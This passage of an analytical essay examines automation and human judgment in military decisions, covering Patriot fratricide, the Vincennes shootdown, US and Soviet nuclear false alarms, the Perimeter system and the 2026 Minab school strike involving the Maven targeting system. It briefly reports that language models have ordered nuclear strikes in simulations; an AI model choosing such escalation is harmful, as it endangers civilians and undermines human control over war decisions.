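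But those nine missiles arrived over 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Some 60 Patriot units were in the field, and the board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which one of them might have observed a friendly aircraft. Even a very small chance of error on each occasion could lead to deaths.

How far a crew can trust an alarm depends heavily on the mix of enemy missiles and friendly aircraft in the sky. Patriot mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But it fired at only nine enemy missiles, so 18 per cent of its targets were friendly. On a rough calculation, if Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the error rate per sortie had stayed the same, the friendly share would have been about 0.2 per cent, and a crew could reasonably have trusted an alarm.

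The board likewise found that the army's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach would be necessary in a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also found that the main military form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and that air-defence systems were bad at sharing what they detected. It recommended fixing IFF, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and letting operators oversee and control the system's major actions.

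Giving operators more control would not be enough on its own. In the Tornado case, the crew did decide to fire, but they had almost no basis for refusing. They were also watching for a very rare event, and later research on Patriot crews has found that people are bad at staying alert for such events.

### The *Vincennes* and the climbing airliner

The Patriot crew trusted a computer that was wrong. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the *Vincennes* had done nearly the opposite.

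On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and Iranian military aircraft used. It left 27 minutes late and flew towards the ship. The cruiser's crew decided that it was an F-14 fighter and warned it repeatedly by radio, but got no answer. Seven minutes after take-off the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

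The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. Aegis recorded its data on magnetic tape, so investigators could compare this data with the crew's memories almost second by second. The U.S. Department of Defense report found that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. In the last minute, however, crew members were reporting that it was descending. One remembered it being at 7,800 feet and 445 knots at a time when Aegis showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots.

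The F-14 label also conflicted with the Aegis record. The main system received only one IFF code from the aircraft, in a mode that civil aircraft use. But a sailor with a separate IFF display briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the display did not follow it automatically and kept picking up replies from around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought the military code had probably come from an aircraft on the ground, in weather that carried radio signals unusually far.

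Once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, contrary evidence had little effect. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The sailor who coordinated track information kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's chief adviser on air threats had the same figures on his own console but didn't check them, saying he had "no reason to doubt" the people making the reports.

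The design of the displays made the mistake easier. Four large screens showed the senior officers each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude, which they had to check on a small console readout. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

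Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty concluded that if the captain had relied only on the data in the ship's command system, he might not have fired. That seems right, because the data would have corrected both errors by showing an unidentified aircraft climbing inside a civil air route, with no sign that it was an F-14.

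Human error may not be the whole explanation. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474. It then adopted 4131, the number that the US frigate *Sides* was using for the same aircraft, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, someone told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the navy jet.

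The 1988 timeline contains some evidence of this. About two minutes before the missiles hit, a console operator briefly selected 4474, which then belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Those readings fit the speed the crew remembered better than the altitude they remembered, 7,800 feet. Fogarty explained one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet differently, as the airliner's altitude while it was falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. If the history office is right, the computer returned an accurate record of the wrong aircraft, and the officers had no obvious warning that the number had been reassigned.

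A fully automatic ship might also have shot down the airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. An automatic rule might well have counted it against Flight 655, as the crew did, that the plane had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had ignored every warning. A learned model could have picked up a similar bias. In the month before the incident, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A model trained on those challenges would have learned that challenged aircraft are almost never civilian, even though well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week.

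### Friendly fire since 2024

Recent cases also involve much human error. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a navy investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment led to the mistake.

On 2 March 2026, early in the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) names a Kuwaiti F/A-18 as the attacker, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*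 (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, a term that could suggest a missile battery.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three F-15Es as destroyed by friendly fire. Valduga (2026) noted in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that officials had still not fully explained why anyone mistook them for enemy aircraft.

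In a similar case on 4 December, an F-16 went down in the same region. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft had fired on it and that the investigation was continuing. The Pentagon now calls such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire.

Until the investigators publish more, neither of the 2026 cases is evidence for or against automatic missile batteries. If pilots fired in both, the cases show that a person making the final choice can still misidentify the target.

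### When automatic fire is acceptable

Automatic fire is easiest to justify against ballistic missiles. They leave little time for discussion, carry nobody, and fly like few friendly aircraft. But Patriot mistook White's F/A-18 for one, so a classification from a single radar should not be enough when friendly aircraft are in the area. A battery with good data links could require confirmation from a second sensor before firing automatically, but one without them, like the battery that shot down the Tornado, shouldn't fire automatically in shared airspace.

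Anti-radiation missiles are a harder case because a landing aircraft can look like one. A short delay helps distinguish them, since a landing aircraft soon changes its path while a missile keeps coming. But the delay also puts the battery at risk, and its commander has to weigh that risk against the chance of killing a friendly crew.

Commanders can also route returning aircraft away from the batteries and allow automatic fire only during a heavy raid, when a high proportion of the objects detected are real missiles. An officer who can see the air traffic for the whole area should decide when to switch it on, because a single battery's crew often can't see all of it. Automatic fire is riskier near civil air routes, because airliners don't carry military IFF and their pilots may not be listening to the military's radio warnings. Fogarty's team thought the pilot of Flight 655 was probably too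 busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop a wrong shot, which takes time and information that the people or software about to fire have not already used. In 1988 the captain of the *Sides*, 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, was in that position. He saw on his own ship's radar that the aircraft was climbing and judged that it was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*' Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his.

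## Nuclear warning and launch

Like the captain of the *Sides*, officers who watch for nuclear attack can be tempted to trust someone else's assessment over their own, and far more is at stake. They work a long way from the sensors and have minutes to decide whether to believe what computers show on their screens. Several times between 1979 and 1983, those screens showed an attack that wasn't happening.

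### Judging, ordering and transmitting

A nuclear response to a warning requires three decisions: judging that an attack is under way, ordering a response, and passing the order to the crews who launch the weapons. States have automated these decisions to different degrees.

Detecting an attack is mostly automated. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites picked up the heat of a burning rocket motor, and computers compared it with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then searched for the missiles themselves. Because the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, a natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

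Officers made the final judgment in a series of conference calls between four command posts. One belonged to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that analyses the sensor data. If a threat looked possible, the officers brought in more senior officers, and if it persisted, they brought in the president. As of October 1980, the calls had never reached the stage that included the president.

Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and an incoming attack would leave little time to do so. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine can take much less. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association notes that the American and Russian presidents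 both keep the option of retaliating before confirming an attack.

Machines do much of the work of transmitting a launch order. The United States used to keep rockets that could broadcast launch orders to its forces from above. But no part of the American system fires the land-based missiles automatically (TWZ, *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*).

### November 1979: exercise data on live screens

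On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow got into the live warning system. As designed, the computer automatically sent the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Defence secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a memo to Carter, which Odom (1979) enclosed with *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at other command posts had noticed that something was wrong. They received some sensor data that NORAD had not processed, and it showed no launches. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

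The National Security Archive gives a more worrying account, in which NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way. Brown was writing to reassure the president, so the timing he gave should be treated with some caution. In any case, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the air force's chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact failure, and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. Either way, the computer had accurately displayed a stored attack scenario, and nothing on the screen marked it as an exercise. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the main remedy, a separate $16 million test centre, so that nobody would need to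 test software on the live system.

### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

At about 2.25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared and the crews switched the engines off, but the screen then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for the first twelve minutes and then showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed, although none had.

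The cause was a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continually sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began randomly replacing some zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they got their data by another route, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving. This explanation is not quite complete, since stray twos cannot account for the 9,000 missiles that appeared at one command post for a few seconds on 28 May.

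According to Hart and Goldwater, air force staff said that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The lack of sensor detections was the strongest reason, and it was available from the start because each post could see some of the sensor data on its own displays.

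Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together the sequence from declassified documents. Three minutes after the first reading, NORAD reported that all was clear, and at 2.40 it assessed the information as false. But at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to a higher level, which set off a standard list of precautions, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the officer wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, since the officer could have ended the alert much earlier.

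NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missiles appeared again. Software it had added to catch the error did not do so in time. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, even though the same system had produced a false attack three days earlier. It took 17 minutes to call off the alert. The people involved were following a fixed rule, although rigidity is more often a criticism of computers.

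Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people caught the machine's error before anyone did anything irrevocable. Starting bombers' engines is a reasonable precaution when they have minutes to escape, and it doesn't send them to attack. Podvig replies that a human in the loop guarantees little if that person is working through a checklist. Both views are partly right, since the officers quickly doubted the screen but their procedures gave them no quick way to act on that doubt.

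In his memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown called the situation "very serious". He also worried that someone might ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones.

According to a famous story about one of these alarms, Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Podvig links it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit the June alarm better, since the screens then showed 220 and 2,020 missiles.

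### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning's reliability as "highest".

Petrov's instructions were to rely on the computer's output, but he decided in less than five minutes that the warning was false. According to The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), his main reason was that he had learned in training to expect a massive attack, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also knew that engineers had rushed the satellites into service. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said the alert seemed suspiciously strong because it had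 passed 28 or 29 levels of checks.

The ground radars showed no missiles, but this was weak evidence of a false alarm at that moment, because they could not detect anything beyond the horizon. Real missiles would have appeared on them only some minutes after the satellites reported a launch. Petrov told the BBC that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, and felt sure the alarm was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

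Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the likely cause. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. The design was brittle, because a precaution that worked on ordinary days made things worse on a day the designers had not foreseen. The year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that one of the two would always have a view free of reflections.

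The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably an overstatement. The computer had already sent the alert to the General Staff automatically, so his choice was whether to confirm or contradict it. Several more command centres would have examined the warning after him, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Contradicting the computer still took courage, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the alert.

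Petrov's best argument, "Nobody starts a war with five missiles," was a good rule for spotting a false alarm from a faulty satellite. But an enemy who knew that Soviet officers reasoned this way could have started a war with five missiles aimed at the leadership.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, it would give about 100 false alarms and there would be about one attack, which it would almost certainly detect. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

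0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. The same arithmetic explains why so many of Patriot's targets in 2003 were friendly aircraft.

The real system's false-alarm rate may be even higher than the invented one. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 detections that possibly threatened North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about two a week, and none was an attack. Over a slightly longer period, officers called a threat assessment conference four times, about once every five months. If only those four count as alarms and the chance of attack is the same as before, fewer than 1 alarm in 500 would be real.

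A second sensor helps greatly if it fails independently. If it has the same invented error rates as the first, and both report an attack on the same day, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. But suppose that on one in ten of the days when the first sensor gives a false alarm, the same fault makes the second give one too. The chance then falls to about 9 per cent. In November 1979 several command posts saw missiles on their screens, but the screens all showed the same false data, so they did not confirm each other.

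The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. If a crisis raises the daily chance to 1 in 100, a single alarm with the original error rates is about 91 per cent likely to be real. A fixed rule is therefore dangerous whether it trusts or dismisses lone alarms. A machine that dismissed them all would be right in quiet years but could be disastrously wrong in a crisis. Nobody can measure the daily chance of nuclear attack, and there are no past nuclear exchanges from which a model could learn it. James Johnson, who studies strategy at the University of Aberdeen, argues in an article for CSIS, a Washington research institute, that an AI system predicting how adversaries would behave in a nuclear crisis would have to rely on synthetic simulations. Language models have sometimes ordered nuclear strikes in simulations of that kind.

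People can't measure the chance either, but they can ask what else is going on in the world and telephone someone. Those advantages shrink in a crisis, because officers who expect an attack will read unclear data as an attack, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet leaders feared that the United States might kill them all before they could order a response. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* cites an American intelligence review that put Soviet warning of an attack at 15 to 30 minutes. The Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in Europe could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes.

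The Soviets built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. Officials would switch it on in a crisis. Its sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as heat, ground shock, changes in air pressure and radioactivity, while the system checked whether it could still reach the top commanders. If it detected explosions and could not reach the commanders, special rockets would take off and broadcast launch orders to missiles in their silos. American intelligence watched a test on 13 November 1984, when the Soviets fired two missiles 40 minutes apart.

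Experts disagree about whether the Soviet system needed human approval to launch. Blair (1993), who brought the system to public attention, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off. According to the journalist David Hoffman in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, Soviet designers drew up a fully automatic version, but the leadership had second thoughts and built a semi-automatic one that left the final step to three duty officers deep underground. *The Dead Hand* (2009) cites interviews in which former Soviet officials suggested that the system might have been fully automatic after all. Other interviewees doubted that it was reliable or that the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

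The semi-automatic version is more likely, because it explains why some people remember a fully automatic design. Part of the dispute may be about which step people mean. Once the command rockets were in the air, they could launch large numbers of missiles without any further human decision, so transmission was automatic. Sensors largely determined whether an attack had happened. The officers in the bunker would have had to decide whether to retaliate, with no superiors to ask and little information beyond what the system gave them. If their orders were to launch whenever the conditions were met, they were acting more as part of the system than as commanders. Russia could settle the matter by releasing the documents.

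### The case for automatic retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. An enemy that thinks it can kill the leadership in the first eight minutes may stop believing the threat, and could be tempted to strike first in a crisis. A machine that will retaliate whatever happens to the leaders removes that temptation. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, traces one version of this argument to the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" that would respond to an attack automatically. Because persuasion could not stop the response, an enemy would gain nothing by testing the resolve of the box's owners.

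The best argument for Perimeter is that it could restrain Soviet leaders from launching on a false alarm. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* report in which Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, who knew the system, explained that the Soviet Union had built it partly to deter itself. A leader who fears losing everything within minutes has a reason to launch on the first alarm. If retaliation is certain, the leader can instead wait to see whether the alarm is false, which in September 1983 would have meant waiting 23 minutes.

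This argument works only for a system that responds to nuclear explosions. A machine that launched on a warning would remove the waiting time that makes the argument attractive, and it would be vulnerable to every false alarm described above. Colonel William Odom, then on the White House staff, objected to launching on warning even when humans gave the order. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, and that a quick launch would mostly hit empty Soviet silos.

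Even a system that waits for explosions can go wrong. Johnson lists accidents, corrupted data and deception by a third party, which might imitate the conditions for launch. Earthquakes and reactor accidents can produce some of the same signals, and a damaged cable can cut off a headquarters' communications. Requiring several signals at once makes a mistake much less likely, but nobody can test the full combination or recall the missiles after launch. Johnson also objects on moral grounds that a machine is not a proper authority, which just war theory requires for taking a country to war.

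Secrecy weakened the Soviet version of the case as well. Perimeter could not have done much to deter Americans who hadn't heard of it, and the public did not learn its details until 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It may still have calmed Soviet leaders, as Zheleznyakov claimed.

Retaliating after a false signal would also be far worse than failing to retaliate after a real attack. It would start a nuclear war, whereas retaliation after a real attack would not save the people already killed. A country can get most of the benefit of automatic retaliation, and still have a person judge whether the attack is real, by keeping missiles on hard-to-find submarines and deciding in advance which surviving officials may order a launch.

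### Rules on AI in nuclear command

According to Johnson, nuclear-armed states agree that the danger of an accidental nuclear exchange outweighs any benefit from automating retaliation. These states' public commitments are narrower than that, and most are not binding.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that AI "should not be in the loop" or decide how and when to use a nuclear weapon. These are policy statements, which a later government can change.

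Congress put part of this into law in the defence authorisation act for 2025. The act says that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A statute is harder to reverse than a posture review, but Congress worded this one as a statement of policy and included no penalty or list of banned systems.

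On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation was notable because China had said little on the subject, but it was a political statement with no means of verification, and Russia was not part of it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it.

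Most of these texts focus on the decision to use nuclear weapons, which nobody is known to have delegated to a computer, and give much less attention to warning, where the false alarms began. The 2022 wording covers the most, since it includes "informing" the president's decision, but keeping a person involved does not limit what AI may do to the information that person sees. The Biden–Xi statement would allow a learned model to classify the satellite signals, merge them with the radar data and give the president an estimate that an attack was 97 per cent certain, as long as the president gave the order to launch.

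Podvig asks readers to imagine the false alarm of June 1980 with an AI-generated assessment on the screen instead of a row of numbers. The random twos that appeared in 1980 looked absurd and differed between command posts, but a learned model's mistaken assessment might look sensible and be the same at every post. Calling NORAD would not help if its staff did not know how the model had reached that assessment.

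After the repairs of 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to compare NORAD's processed data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. NORAD also gained a screen that showed what it was sending to everyone else. A similar rule for AI could require that satellite and radar readings appear on separate displays that the model cannot alter, and that the officers watching them have the authority to end an alert.

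## Selecting targets from a database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, cruise missiles hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab. An American database still listed the building as part of an Iranian naval base. People who plan strikes on buildings usually have months or years to check their targets, because buildings don't move. Their mistakes should therefore be easier to catch than the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers had minutes to find out whether the missiles on their screens were real.

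### How a record becomes a target

*When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, describes the six phases of targeting in American doctrine. The commander sets objectives. The staff develop and rank targets, then work out which weapons would suit each one. The commander then decides what to strike and assigns forces. Units plan and carry out the missions, and the staff assess the damage.

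The Minab strike probably went wrong in the second phase, target development. In this phase, officers must confirm that a building is a lawful target now. Doctrine requires them to consult every kind of intelligence rather than just accepting the label in a database.

That label often comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the military's main target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, MIDB's automated replacement is years behind schedule. Some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

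A naval base would normally be a "deliberate target", one that planners choose well in advance. Former officials described the process to the journalist Reed Albergotti for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets that analysts have compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. An optional step called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target.

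Several of the checks on a target start from the same database record, so they can all miss the same error. A lawyer asked whether a naval base is a lawful target will correctly say yes, even if the building recorded as one is now a school. Just Security notes that a legal review based on the DIA's old label would not have exposed the mistake. Command posts had a similar problem in November 1979, when their screens all showed the same false data, but their officers could also check the sensor readings.

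### What Maven adds

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to train software to find objects in drone footage and other imagery. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. The programme's main product is now the Maven Smart System, usually called Maven.

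Maven puts radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data on one map. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Arms Control Association) reports a talk in which a Pentagon official explained that Maven can also identify the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and suggest a direction of attack and a weapon. Albergotti adds that it can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Maven also takes in document summaries from language models, which at the start of the war included Anthropic's Claude. Palantir's technology chief said in October that the Pentagon had since replaced Claude (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

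A wrong entry in a target database can lead to a strike on a school even if the image recognition and language models work perfectly.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as would have been possible before. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could cut work from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decision to shoot (DefenseScoop). On that description, Maven is decision support, but it also influences which sites people consider and how long they have for each one.

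### The building at Minab

The school building was once part of a compound belonging to the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area from as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

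In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. Officers at Central Command reportedly used the old label to prepare the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

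The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. That is far too old, but it does not fully explain the mistake. An image from about 2019 should have shown the fence and the new entrances, since an analyst spotted the changes that year. A reviewer who expects a naval base may see nothing strange in a walled yard. The changes become obvious when the reviewer compares that image with one from 2012 or asks what the building is used for today.

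In 2020, GAO had also warned more generally of long-standing deficiencies in the target database system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) lists ignored warnings among the causes American officials have given reporters. The people who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March could not yet say who had failed to verify the data, although the error did not surprise current and former officials.

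The missiles hit between about 10.00 and 10.45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were at school. Just Security counts three strikes on the compound in rapid succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The second strike hit that room. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone assessed the first strike before the next missiles hit.

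The database performed its basic function of returning exactly what was stored. The entry had been correct in 2012. Similarly, the database in the earlier example kept returning a 60-tonne limit for a bridge after it was damaged.

### What is known and what officials have told reporters

The building's history is well established, because anyone can buy or look up the satellite images. The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is also strong. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring naval facility that day, and munitions experts found that fragments in photographs were consistent with one. No other country in the war is known to have that missile. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike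 hit the school with two cruise missiles and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Donald Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Cooper, however, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. He also told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026)). If so, the base was a lawful target, but the school on the other side of the fence was not.

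Unnamed officials are the source for most of what has been reported about events inside the American military, including the DIA's label, the 2019 note and the failure to check either. Several news organisations have published compatible accounts, which makes the story more credible, but they may have relied on some of the same officials.

The Pentagon's own findings could settle much of this. An outside investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that in July more than two dozen senators demanded the findings within a week, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on. In October Bloomberg reported that senior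 officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not done so on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. The UN mission's count of 157, including 123 children, is probably the safest to use, since neither government produced it. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not treat this as a final count. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers, and Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults. The senators noted that if the Iranian officials' figure is right, the strike killed more civilians than any American military mistake since 1991, when the United States bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400.

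### Did people or Maven fail?

Albergotti's sources, who spoke less than three weeks after the strike, blamed people. They said the Pentagon mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base would have come from the list that analysts had built over decades. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

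In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had played a larger role, citing people involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's report, Maven used the outdated record and recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some Central Command staff then trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike.

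Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts can be reconciled. Albergotti's sources explain how the wrong label got into the system and stayed there, and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it at the final stage. Palantir can also be right in a narrow sense, because software that recommends a building listed as a naval base has not malfunctioned. But a buyer could reasonably expect a targeting system to prominently show that its information about a building is seven years old.

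The main disagreement is over whether Maven made the reviewers less careful. Bloomberg's sources knew more about the inquiry than anyone could have in March. But "too much confidence" is a judgement about other people's state of mind, and officials may find it convenient to blame software or junior staff. Experiments on automation bias make the claim plausible. The best evidence would be records of which images reviewers opened for the Minab site and how long they spent on it.

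Staff cuts may have mattered as much as the software. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialists assessed the site before the strike. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon programme behind their work had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. The specialists would have started by asking who used the buildings around the base, which could have exposed the error because that question doesn't depend on the DIA's label.

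### Belgrade, 1999

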